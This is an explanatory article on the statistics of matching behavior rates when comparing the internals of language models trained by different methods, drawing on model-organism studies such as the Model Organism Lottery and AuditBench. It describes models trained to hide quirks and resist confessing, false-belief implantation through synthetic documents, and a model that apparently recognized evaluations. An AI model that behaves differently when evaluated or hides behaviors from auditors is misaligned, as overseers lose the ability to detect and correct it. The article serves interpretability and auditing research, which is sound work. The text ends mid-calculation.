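# Comparing the internals of differently trained models at equal behavior

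## Why behavior gets in the way of comparing models' internals

A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People design the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose what the network learns, and nobody can simply read it off the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts interpretability with behavioral testing, which examines only a model's outputs.

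Much of this work compares models. For example, a researcher may train one copy of a language model on example conversations and another by trial and error, then ask whether the two methods change the model's internals differently. The answer also affects how far to trust interpretability tools. Researchers often test these tools on models deliberately trained to have a known behavior. If a tool's success depends on the training method, its results on those models may predict little about how well it works on others.

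Two copies of a model that were trained differently will usually behave differently as well. If one shows a behavior more often than the other, the difference in their internals may reflect only that. Researchers therefore use behavior matching, in which they make or select models whose behavior rates are equal within a stated tolerance and then compare the internals. A behavior rate is the share of responses to a fixed set of prompts that show a given behavior. For a capability such as arithmetic, researchers match scores on a fixed test instead.

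### Activations, layers and representations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the current token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the current token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

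A model's activations are the numbers that flow through its layers. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same. A representation is the pattern of activations that a model produces for an input at a given layer. OLMo2-1B, a small open model with about a billion weights, has 16 layers, so it has 16 representations of a sentence about cake, and these can differ from layer to layer.

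### Ways to compare internals

The most compact way to compare two models' internals is with a similarity score, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly the two models' representations arrange the same inputs. The score is higher when sentences that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. It does not depend on which individual neurons carry which information.

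Model diffing studies a model's internals by comparing them with those of a related model, usually the base model it was trained from. Google DeepMind's interpretability team likens this to reviewing a large program as a series of small "diffs" instead of reading a million lines at once. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) argue in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that the effects of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, should be easier to understand than the whole model because fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training. Some diffing methods are little more than subtraction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on three simple methods, which subtract weights, subtract average activations on generic text, and compare output probabilities. Other methods learn a dictionary of concepts for both models and look for entries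 that only one of them uses. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Anthropic used diffing to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, came to behave as if it recognized evaluations.

A probe is a small, usually linear classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. If a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

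A circuit is a group of components and connections that carry out a computation. Researchers check a proposed circuit by disabling or replacing its parts, and can then ask whether two models use the same circuit for the same task.

The remaining tools are meant to name a hidden behavior. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer plain questions about them. In their example, a model has learned to give hints about the secret word "tree" without ever saying it, and the oracle identifies the word. The logit lens shows which words activations from the middle of a model would favor if they went straight to the output. The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers. Activation steering can exaggerate whatever training changed by adding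 the average difference between the trained and base models' activations to the model's activations as it writes. All of these methods end in a guess or a list of words that a judge can grade, so each tool is scored by how often it gets the behavior right.

### Ways to train in the same behavior

Researchers can grade a guess about a model only if they know the right answer, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known behavior. This behavior is called a quirk. It has a trigger (the context that brings it out) and a reaction (what the model then does). Models with the same quirk but different training are called variants.

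The simplest way to install a quirk is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes a given text more probable, token by token. The text can be a transcript in which an assistant shows the behavior. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors. They used 6,000 conversations per behavior, half of them demonstrations and half ordinary chat, and trained only on the assistant's side.

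SFT can also use synthetic documents, which describe the behavior or the false belief without demonstrating it in conversation. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Starting from a description of a world in which the fact is true, a language model proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. The model being taught the fact was trained on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, with a masked tag at the start of each document. Without the web pages and the tag, it brought up the implanted fact in unrelated answers. A model trained this way has to apply what it learned from documents about baking to its own replies.

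Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, works from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, training minimizes

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly training ties the model to its starting point. The quantity falls when training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If the two responses differ only in the quirk, the model mostly learns the quirk, whereas SFT on the preferred response also teaches its style and everything else in it.

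In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the reward represents human preferences, developers usually first train a separate reward model on preference data. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents DPO as a way to skip that step and train the model directly on the same data.

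In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, and it picks up the teacher's quirk because those outputs contain it. Several papers also call SFT on transcripts "transcript distillation", even when no teacher with the quirk is involved. Below, "distillation" refers only to training a student on the outputs of a teacher that has the quirk.

### The Model Organism Lottery

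Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, put most of these methods side by side. They chose three harmless quirks:

- CakeBake: the model holds eight false beliefs about baking cakes, including the 450°F oven, a quarter cup of vanilla extract and butter straight from the freezer.
- ItalianFood: the model leans toward Italian dishes when the subject is food.
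- MilitarySubmarine: the model brings up submarines when the subject is military.

They trained each quirk into two small base models, OLMo2-1B and Google's gemma-3-1b-it, by seven methods. Six are post-hoc, meaning that they add the quirk after the model's ordinary training is finished. These six are DPO, SFT on transcripts and SFT on synthetic documents, each in an unmixed version that uses only quirk data and a mixed version that adds one unrelated example for every quirk example. The SFT transcripts are the prompts and preferred responses from the post-hoc DPO pairs, so within a family, DPO and transcript SFT use largely the same texts but train on them differently.

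The seventh method, integrated DPO, imitates a quirk that arises during normal development. OLMo's developers published their whole training pipeline, which let Szablewski and colleagues rerun its DPO stage with quirk data worked into the original preference dataset. Less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs were altered or added. None of the seven methods uses RL.

Combining seven methods, three quirks and two base models gives 42 models. The team also retrained the seven OLMo CakeBake variants with two other orderings of the training data, which adds 14. They trained five more submarine models on wholly synthetic data to test the effect of the data's source, bringing the total to 61.

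A further 96 models are distilled students. For each quirk and base model there are eight teachers: the seven trained variants and a model that was only instructed to show the quirk. Each teacher has two students, one trained on mixed data and one on unmixed data. Teacher and student always have different base models, so OLMo teachers are paired with Gemma students and vice versa. This pairing keeps the comparison free of subliminal learning, an effect in which a model's outputs pass on its traits through signals hidden in the data.

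For each quirk, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to give the variants a similar quirk expression rate (QER), the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the quirk. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method.

### Two possible causes for one difference

Suppose they had skipped that adjustment. Consider two hypothetical models with the submarine quirk. One, trained with SFT on documents, mentions submarines in 60% of its responses to military prompts. The other, trained with DPO, does so in 20%. A researcher applies an activation oracle 100 times to each model, and it identifies the quirk 45 times in the SFT model and 15 times in the DPO model.

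These results don't show whether training on documents leaves a more legible trace, because training method and strength of behavior changed together, which is a confound. The success rates have the same three-to-one ratio as the behavior rates. Any variant that mentions submarines in 60% of its responses may be easy to read, however it was trained, because a strong habit takes a larger change to the network than a weak one. The training method might instead account for the whole gap, or each might account for part of it. The four numbers are consistent with all three explanations.

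This problem arises in AuditBench, where Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator tools that read or alter a model's internals. The tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for document-trained models that had received one kind of further training against confessing, but the rate stayed near 34% for the corresponding transcript-trained models. The training method may well be the cause, since documents put the behavior into words and the document-trained models also confess to it more readily. But as Szablewski and colleagues point out, AuditBench does not hold the strength of the behavior equal across variants, so differences in strength could explain some of the gap.

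The problem also arises in models without hidden quirks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tests whether the order of training tasks has a lasting effect on a small image network. A network that learns task A and then task B tends to forget A, so its internals may differ from those of a network that learned B and then A simply because the two networks are now good at different things.

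### Equal behavior does not imply equal internals

Matching models on behavior is useful because models that behave alike can still differ inside. If they couldn't, the comparison would have only one possible result. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examined two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search for images, and the other was conventionally trained to reproduce that picture. Their internals differ radically, and the difference is unusually easy to inspect because each hidden neuron's activity over the whole canvas can be displayed as an image. Networks that draw a single picture are very different from language models, but the example shows that networks can produce the same output with different internals.

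Mutlu's networks are a more ordinary example. The two networks in each pair learned the digits 0–4 and 5–9 in opposite orders, then received identical training on all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by a modest 0.139 on average, measured as 1 minus the mean CKA of two layers, so that 0 is perfect agreement. Some pairs of language models differ more starkly. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two cake-baking models with the same quirk rate, one of which breaks down into repetition in ordinary chat.

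*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) sets out that, for a broad class of models, if two models assign exactly the same probabilities to every output, and one satisfies a condition on how varied its representations are, then their representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. This result covers only the representations from which the models compute their output probabilities, not the earlier layers. In practice, separately trained models don't have exactly equal probabilities, and near-equality is not always enough to make their representations similar. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit to the data and still have dissimilar representations. A shared behavior rate is a much looser constraint than equal or nearly equal probabilities,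 because two models that each mention submarines in 75% of their answers about war may do so on different prompts and in different words.

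## Deciding whether to match: what it removes and what it can add

Matching models on behavior is the right step for finding out how internals differ between training methods among models that behave alike, but not for finding out what a training method does to internals overall.

Suppose a company is choosing between DPO and SFT and wants to know which will leave its model easier to audit. It will train with its usual recipe and accept whatever behavior results. If SFT produces a stronger habit, and stronger habits are easier to detect, then easier detection is one of SFT's effects, and a comparison at equal behavior would mislead the company by removing it. The company needs to know the method's total effect, including any difference in internals that comes with a difference in behavior.

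An auditor, by contrast, needs to know how models differ at equal behavior. She may receive a model that mentions submarines in 40% of its answers about war, without knowing how its developer trained it. She wants to know whether a tool that worked on document-trained model organisms with the same rate will also work on this one. Comparing models with rates of 60% and 20% won't help her much.

The total effect and the difference at equal behavior can have opposite signs, and both can be correct. Measuring one and reporting it as the other is an error.

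### When matching removes a spurious difference

Suppose a tool's score follows the same formula for every training method:

score = 0.5 × behavior rate + 10

A model with a rate of 60 scores 0.5 × 60 + 10 = 40, and a model with a rate of 20 scores 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20. If different methods produced the two models, the tool seems to work twice as well on the first method's models. The researcher then retrains both models, one with less data and one with more, until each has a rate of 40. Both now score 30, and the apparent effect of the method is gone. The original 20-point gap was real, but the difference in rate accounted for all of it.

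Szablewski and colleagues call the degree to which a variant expresses its quirk "a central confounder". They tuned the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly all variants expressed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated DPO variant's on held-out prompts. If the formula above held for their tools, a 6-point gap in rate would shift a score by 3 points.

The example works because the formula is the same for both methods. Suppose instead that method A's models score 0.5 × rate + 10 and method B's score 0.25 × rate + 20. At a rate of 40, both score 30, so the method seems not to matter. But at a rate of 60, A's models lead 40 to 35, and at a rate of 20, B's lead 25 to 20. A match at one rate therefore supports a conclusion only about that rate.

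### When matching creates a difference

Now suppose that the behavior has two internal sources. S is the signal the researcher wants to study, for example a pattern of activations that represents submarines. U is some other internal change that also raises the rate. It could be a tendency to write longer answers, which leaves more room for a submarine to come up. The behavior rate is

R = S + U

with S and U measured in the percentage points they contribute. Both vary from one training run to the next, independently of each other, following normal distributions with a standard deviation of 5. Under method A, S averages 20 and U averages 10, so R averages 30. Under method B, S averages 20 and U averages 0, so R averages 20. The methods do not differ in S, and a researcher who measured S in every run would see that.

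Suppose the researcher matches first, keeping only the runs with R = 25. The expected value of S in those runs follows in a few steps:

1. A run of method A with R = 25 falls 5 points short of that method's average of 30.
2. The shortfall has to come from S, from U or from both, so (S − 20) + (U − 10) = −5.
3. S and U vary independently and by equal amounts, so neither is the likelier source. On average each accounts for half of the shortfall, or 2.5 points.
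4. The expected S in these runs is therefore 20 − 2.5 = 17.5.
5. A run of method B with R = 25 lies 5 points above that method's average of 20. Half of the excess belongs to S, so the expected S is 20 + 2.5 = 22.5.

The selected runs show a 5-point difference in S, although the two methods have the same S, because the researcher has compared A's unlucky runs with B's lucky ones. Such runs are common, since about a quarter of A's runs have rates of 25 or less. Training more models would only make the estimate of this false difference more precise. Choosing a different target doesn't help either, because at R = 20 the expected S is still 5 points apart, at 15 for A and 20 for B.

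For normal distributions in general, the expected S at a rate r is

E[S | R = r] = μ_S + w (r − μ_R), where w = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_U²)

Here μ_S and μ_R are the method's averages, and σ_S and σ_U are the standard deviations. In the example, w = 25 / (25 + 25) = 0.5, and the false difference is w times the 10-point gap between the methods' average rates, or 5 points. If U had a standard deviation of 1, w would be 0.96 and the false difference would be 9.6 points. Selection produces the largest false difference when the signal of interest accounts for most of the variation between runs.

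A researcher can avoid selecting runs by changing how method A is run, for instance by training on fewer examples, but this adjustment can itself create a difference between A and B. Suppose it lowers only S, and the researcher continues until A's average rate is 20. A then has S = 10 and U = 10, while B still has S = 20 and U = 0. The adjustment produced the entire 10-point difference in S.

| What the researcher does | Average S, method A | Average S, method B | A minus B |
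|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every run | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Keeps only runs with R = 25 | 17.5 | 22.5 | −5 |
| Lowers only S in A until R averages 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Lowers S and U in A by a third each, so R averages 20 | 13.3 | 20 | −6.7 |
| Lowers only U in A until R averages 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Each of these numbers is accurate as a description. Once the adjustment has lowered S, A's models with a rate of 20 have half as much S as B's, because more of their behavior comes from U. An auditor who examines models with that rate would want to know this. But it would be wrong to conclude that method A, run as designed, produces less S than method B.

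This case differs from the tool-score example in how many internal quantities add up to the rate. If a single underlying strength drives both the behavior and the tool's score, models with equal rates also have equal strength, and matching does what the researcher hopes. If the behavior has several sources, models with equal rates can still differ in the strength of each source.

### Behavior is an effect of the internals

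A post-treatment variable is a quantity that the treatment under study affects. Here the treatment is the training method. Conditioning on a post-treatment variable, either by selecting cases based on it or by controlling for it in a regression, can bias an estimate of the treatment's effect.

A confounder in the strict sense is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, such as illness that leads people both to take a drug and to die. A finished model's behavior rate is not a confounder in this sense, because it is a result of training. The researcher chose the training method, training changed the weights, the weights produce the activations, and the activations produce the behavior. (In RL, the model's responses during training do shape its later weights, but the rate measured at the end doesn't.) When an activation oracle scores better on a model with a higher rate, this is probably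 because the score and the rate depend on the same internals.

Matching can still be worth doing, because training doses have no common unit. Nobody can say whether 40,000 synthetic documents are a larger dose than 6,000 conversations. If a document-trained model shows its quirk three times as often as a DPO model, the researcher may simply have trained it more heavily. The behavior rate provides a rough common scale for comparing doses.

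The statistical literature allows this use in some cases. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, concluded that no single approach suits all observational studies, where the researcher does not assign the treatment. Adjusting for a post-treatment variable and leaving it alone can both produce bias, for different reasons. He thought adjustment might be advisable in two circumstances. The first is when the variable is a plausible stand-in for something important that was not measured before the treatment. In his example, the test scores of high school sophomores stand in for their missing scores from before high school. The second is when the groups differ substantially on a variable, such as hormone use, that the treatment was not expected to change much. In both circumstances, he recommended checking how much the conclusion depends on assumptions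 about the treatment's effect on that variable.

Behavior matching partly resembles the use of the sophomore scores, with the quirk rate standing in for a training dose that has no common unit. High school presumably changes a sophomore's scores somewhat, but most of the variation was there before. A quirk rate, by contrast, comes almost entirely from the training, so much of what matching removes may be the effect of the method itself.

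Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give stricter advice for experiments, telling researchers not to control for post-treatment variables or select data by them. They imagine a trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. The class makes many students more interested in politics, especially those from richer families. If a researcher then compares only the students with low interest, those who took the class come mostly from the poorest families, while those who didn't take it include many whose interest the class would have raised. The class can then appear to reduce turnout even if it has no effect on it.

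They also ran a real experiment, in which 1,234 people read a short biography of a Colorado judge. For a random part of the sample, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. But it appeared to raise support by 0.257 among participants who placed themselves within one point of her on a seven-point ideology scale, and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest. The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it, even though the two groups matched on distance from her.

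Conditioning on a variable the treatment could have affected is common even among people trained to avoid it. Montgomery and colleagues found it in 35 of 75 experimental studies that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014. They also warn that a balance test can't rule out the problem, because finding no difference between the groups doesn't establish that the treatment's effect on the variable is exactly zero, and an average effect of zero can hide effects on individuals. A good match in behavior rates is therefore no evidence against bias, as in the example with S and U, where the rates matched exactly.

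They recommend instead adjusting only for things measured before the treatment. Asking people questions beforehand can change how they respond to the treatment, a problem that *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyzes. Testing a language model doesn't change its weights, so a researcher can measure the base model as thoroughly as she likes and then start every method from the same copy.

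Another option is to change the intermediate variable directly, but Montgomery and colleagues regard this as very difficult, because the intervention must affect the intermediate variable without otherwise affecting the outcome. This is even harder for trained models. Behavior comes from the internals, so a training setting can't change the behavior rate without changing the internals too. At most, a researcher can hope for a setting that doesn't affect the particular signal under study, as in the last row of the table.

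### Comparing units by what they would have done

Conditioning on an observed intermediate variable has a valid causal interpretation only if the variable's value is essentially random once the treatment and the measured background variables are fixed (Jiang, Yang and Ding, 2022). Behavior rates rarely meet this condition, because whatever made one run's rate unusually high probably affected its internals too.

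Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed principal stratification as a way around the problem. It groups units by the values that the intermediate variable would take under each treatment, instead of by the value it actually took. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* applies the idea to American air quality rules. When the government designates a county as too polluted, the county has to plan how to reduce its pollution. Some counties would have cleaner air with the designation than without it, and others would not. If P_i(0) and P_i(1) are the pollution changes in county i without and with the designation, the pair (P_i(0), P_i(1)) defines the county's stratum. The effect on mortality Y within a stratum s is

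τ(s) = E[ Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) | (P_i(0), P_i(1)) = s ]

The designation can't move a county from one stratum to another, because the stratum already describes what would happen with and without the designation. Any comparison within a stratum is therefore a causal effect, and the lecture slides *Principal Stratification* list this property alongside Frangakis and Rubin's definitions. But each county either receives the designation or doesn't, so nobody observes both of the results that define its stratum.

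With models, a researcher can come close to observing both outcomes by running both methods on the same training setup, meaning the same base model, quirk and random seed. The setups in which both methods give a rate of 25 would form a stratum of equal behavior.

The example with S and U shows why this may still not give her what she wants. If the luck of a setup carries over completely from one method to the other, A's rate is 10 points above B's in every setup, so the stratum of equal behavior is empty. If luck doesn't carry over at all, some setups reach 25 under both methods, and in those S averages 17.5 under A and 22.5 under B. The 5-point difference is a real causal effect for those setups, but they are unusual because A's rate happened to be lower than usual and B's higher than usual. Across all setups, the effect on S is still zero.

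### What brain researchers learned from matching performance

Neuroscientists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When two groups of people, or one group under two conditions, differ in how well they do a task, a difference in their brain activity may reflect only the difference in performance. One solution is to equalize performance before comparing activity.

A much-discussed example comes from research on consciousness. People usually perform better on stimuli they report seeing, so brain activity linked to awareness may really be linked to accuracy. To separate the two, Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a second shape that made the first harder to see. Accuracy is high when the delay between the shapes is very short or very long and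 dips in between, so a shorter and a longer delay can give the same accuracy. People identified the first shape about equally well at delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but they reported seeing it less often at 33 milliseconds. In brain scans, the greater awareness at 100 milliseconds was associated with activity in a specific part of the prefrontal cortex.

Samaha (2015), in *How best to study the function of consciousness?*, credits this design with ruling out differences in attention, arousal and motivation, because those should also change accuracy. He also notes that the experimenter has to show physically different stimuli to equalize performance, and the brain may be responding to those physical differences. A researcher who equalizes quirk rates by giving one method more data than another has a similar problem, since the extra data may have side effects such as damage to general abilities.

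The stimuli did matter. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, reproduced the behavioral result with 30 students but explained it differently. At the short delay, the two shapes fuse into one image, and people can infer the target from four small black triangles left visible around it. At the long delay, they see the target itself, so people used different cues to reach equal accuracy. In a second experiment, people had to find a missing dot, which gave them the same cue at every delay. Reported awareness was then about equal at the delays with equal accuracy.

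The measure of performance mattered too. Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, repeated the original experiment and found that the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a task free of response bias. FORRT's online atlas of replications does list one successful replication of the original finding, by Maniscalco and Lau in 2016. But the critics' results show that people can reach the same score in different ways under two conditions, just as two models can have the same R with different shares of S and U.

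Other researchers tried to correct for performance mathematically instead of equalizing it. One method compared only the trials with correct answers, so that accuracy was 100% in both conditions, and then subtracted an estimate of the lucky guesses. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, argue that this relies on an outdated model of perception, in which the brain processes a stimulus either fully or not at all. Their simulations show that the correction removes only part of the influence of performance. Comparing two models only on responses that show the quirk carries a similar risk, because the tendency behind the quirk may still be much stronger in one model than in the other.

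Researchers comparing groups of people can match them by choosing whom to include. *Seeking Optimal Region-Of-Interest (ROI) Single-Value Summary Measures for fMRI Studies* describes a dataset of patients, their siblings and healthy volunteers, limited to people who scored above 70% on a memory task. The objection is that patients who do well on a task most patients find hard are not typical, just as A's runs with R = 25 are not typical runs.

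Changing the task avoids that problem but brings back the different stimuli. In the "n-back" memory task, people compare each item with the one shown n steps earlier, so a larger n is harder. *Motor co-activation in siblings of patients with juvenile myoclonic epilepsy* compared siblings doing the 1-back version with healthy volunteers doing the 2-back version. Median accuracy was 77% for the siblings and 88% for the volunteers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Activity in the siblings' motor areas still fell less during the task, as it had when both groups did the same version. That makes poor performance a less likely explanation, although the groups were now doing different versions of the task.

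*Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents* compares participants with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, to a comparison group. The participants with the syndrome were less accurate on all four tasks, scoring 62.1% against 86.7% on one based on Tetris. The researchers compared the full groups, then repeated the analysis on subgroups matched for accuracy. The two maps of group differences correlated at 0.77 to 0.90, depending on the task. Some of that agreement is expected because the matched participants were also in the full groups. Even so, reporting both analyses shows that the main differences don't depend on the decision to match.

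Samaha also suggests checking whether brain activity still varies with awareness when the stimulus is held constant. The equivalent for models is to check whether the internal measure rises with the behavior rate across several runs of one method. If it doesn't, selecting runs by their rate will neither remove nor create much of a difference. If it does, the check doesn't show whether selection will remove a difference or create one. In the example with S and U, expected S rises by half a point for every point of R within each method, the same slope as in the tool-score example, where matching was harmless.

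### A rule for choosing

Before training anything, the researcher can write down the sentence that the result is supposed to support.

If a researcher wants to claim that method A produces more of a given signal than method B, she should not match the models on behavior. She should start both methods from the same base model, fix the recipes in advance, keep every run, and report the behavior rates as a second result. Where the recipes' doses are arbitrary, she can run each method at several doses and show all the results, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a heavier dose for a property of the method.

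A researcher should match if she wants to claim that, among models that show the quirk 40% of the time, a tool works better on those trained with method A. Adjusting the dose for a whole method and keeping every run at that dose is safer than selecting individual runs that happen to have the right rate. She should also report the unmatched comparison. Reaching the common rate by two routes helps too, for example by using fewer examples in one set of runs and a lower learning rate in another. If the difference between the methods changes with the route, at least part of it comes from how she matched them.

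## Measuring the behavior to be matched

To measure a behavior rate, a researcher must choose the prompts, the number of responses to each prompt, the definition of the behavior, and the person or program that decides whether a response shows it. Each choice can change the measured rate even though the model stays the same. Some choices favor one training method over another, which can make two models appear matched when they are not.

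### The quirk expression rate and the control rate

Szablewski and colleagues measure the quirk expression rate (QER) with 435 trigger prompts held out of the training data. Each variant writes one response to each prompt, and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each response once against written criteria. The QER is the percentage of responses judged to show the quirk, so 131 of 435 would give a QER of 30.1%.

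The control rate is the same calculation on 1,000 prompts unrelated to the quirk. It distinguishes a variant that mentions submarines only when the subject is military from one that mentions them everywhere. In an earlier version of the paper, control rates averaged 1.15% across the variants and never exceeded 4.3%, compared with 0.2% for the base models.

The trigger prompts resemble the prompts that the DPO and transcript variants saw in training, because both come from the same source. The document-trained variants learned from news articles and advertisements instead, so they may need a broader habit to reach the same rate on these prompts. The submarine control rates in the earlier version fit this explanation. The document-trained variants brought up submarines in 1.6% to 3.4% of control responses, and the DPO variants in 0.1% to 0.4%. The cake variants show no such pattern. A second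 set of trigger prompts, written without reference to any training data, would be a fairer test.

Unrelated prompts also make it easy to pass a test of whether a quirk depends on its trigger. Wang and colleagues use a stricter test for a set of medical models, each trained to favor a certain kind of answer for a certain kind of patient. One bias is toward aggressive treatment for young patients. The control cases are also medical and offer an aggressive option, but the patient is older. Wang and colleagues accept a model only if it chooses the aggressive option in at least 60% of the cases with young patients and at most 30% of the control cases. A model that recommends aggressive treatment to everyone fails this test, but it could have a control rate of zero on unrelated prompts, such as questions about poetry.

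For a fixed number of responses, it is usually best to sample one per prompt. Responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, so five responses to each of 87 prompts give a less precise average than one response to each of 435. But with only one response per prompt, we can't tell whether a variant mentions submarines half the time on every prompt or every time on half of the prompts.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, has to be the same for all variants. A low temperature can also hide differences between them. Suppose that a mention of submarines depends on one token, which has a probability of 55% in one variant and 95% in another. At a temperature of 1, the variants mention submarines in 55% and 95% of samples. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable token, so both variants mention them in 100% of samples.

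### What counts as the behavior

The judge in the Lottery suite receives a response and a list of criteria, and marks each criterion as detected or not. Paraphrases and indirect references count. The one criterion for submarines requires both a military setting and a reference to submarines. There are two criteria for Italian food, and meeting either is enough. The response must make Italian food its main recommendation or rank it above the alternatives, so a passing mention of pasta doesn't count.

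For cakes there are eight criteria, one for each false belief, but a response counts only if it contains the false belief its prompt is about. For example, if the prompt asks about oven temperature, a response that correctly gives 350°F and then recommends frozen butter does not count.

This rule affects which variants match. Suppose two variants each give the relevant false belief in 30% of their replies. The first never gives any of the other seven false beliefs, while the second gives at least one of them in half of its remaining replies. The variants match if only the relevant belief counts, but if any false belief counts, their rates are 30% and 65%.

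A difference of this kind may explain a discrepancy between two papers. Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with two cake-baking variants from the Lottery suite, and a figure caption gives both a rate of 71%, whereas Szablewski and colleagues' own measure gives about 30%. Wang and colleagues' appendix L covers the suite's quirks, its training methods and its models' results on other tests, but neither the appendix nor the main text specifies the prompts, judge or scoring rule behind the 71%. Counting any of the eight beliefs would raise the rate, and so would asking for whole recipes, which leave room for several of them. The 71% could also be a mix-up, since Szablewski and colleagues' earlier version gives rates of 71% to 74% for the OLMo submarine variants. Without the missing details about the measurement, nobody can tell whether the two variants match in the sense intended for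 the original suite.

### Rates before training

Base models already show these behaviors occasionally. OLMo's rates before quirk training are 3.2% for cakes, 3.0% for Italian food and 20.7% for submarines. The submarine rate is high because submarines are a normal topic in answers about naval warfare.

The rise above the base rate may therefore be better to match than the rate itself, because quirk training causes only the rise. Model diffing also compares a variant with its base model, so at best it can detect the change.

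For variants of one base model, it makes no difference whether we match the rate of the behavior or its rise over the base model, because equal rates imply equal rises. The choice matters when the base models or the quirks differ. In the earlier version of the Lottery paper, the integrated DPO submarine variants had nearly identical rates, 73.1% for OLMo and 72.9% for Gemma, but OLMo had risen 54.9 points from 18.2% and Gemma 57.7 points from 15.2%. The differences between quirks can be much larger. Wang and colleagues' medical base model chose the aggressive option for young patients in 30% of cases, and rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis for women in 4%. A trained rate of 75% would be a rise of 45 points for the first bias and 71 for the second.

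Subtraction has a weakness of its own, since a behavior with a base rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 points. An alternative is to divide the rise by the room that was available:

(p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the rate after training and b is the base rate. If training only ever adds the behavior, this is the share of previously unaffected responses that now show it. The share is 67% for the OLMo submarine variant and 68% for Gemma's, so they match well on this scale. There is no general reason to prefer one scale, and an auditor without access to the base model can use only the plain rate. Reporting p and b separately lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

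### How judge errors break a match

Szablewski and colleagues checked their judge against labelled reference responses. It was right about 99% of the time for cakes and submarines, and 88.6% of the time for Italian food, where the criteria leave more to interpretation. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

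When half of the labelled responses show the quirk, guessing gives 50% agreement. That makes κ (0.886 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.77 for Italian food and 0.97 for the other two quirks.

Kappa doesn't reveal whether the judge mostly misses the behavior or mostly sees it where it is absent. That takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of responses with the behavior that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of responses without it that the judge correctly passes over. If the true rate is p, then

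observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The published figures allow a rough guess at sensitivity and specificity for Italian food. The base model's observed rate is 3.0%, so the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that, and specificity must be about 0.97 or higher. If specificity was also 0.97 on the labelled responses, and half of those responses showed the quirk, then sensitivity was about 0.80, because the two have to average 0.886.

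Now suppose that the judge reads one variant's style better than another's. Variant A slips Italian dishes into its advice, and the judge detects 80% of the cases. Variant B praises Italian food openly, and the judge detects 95%. Specificity is 0.97 for both. If the true rates are 12.0% for A and 10.0% for B, the observed rates are

- A: 0.80 × 12.0% + 0.03 × 88.0% = 12.2%
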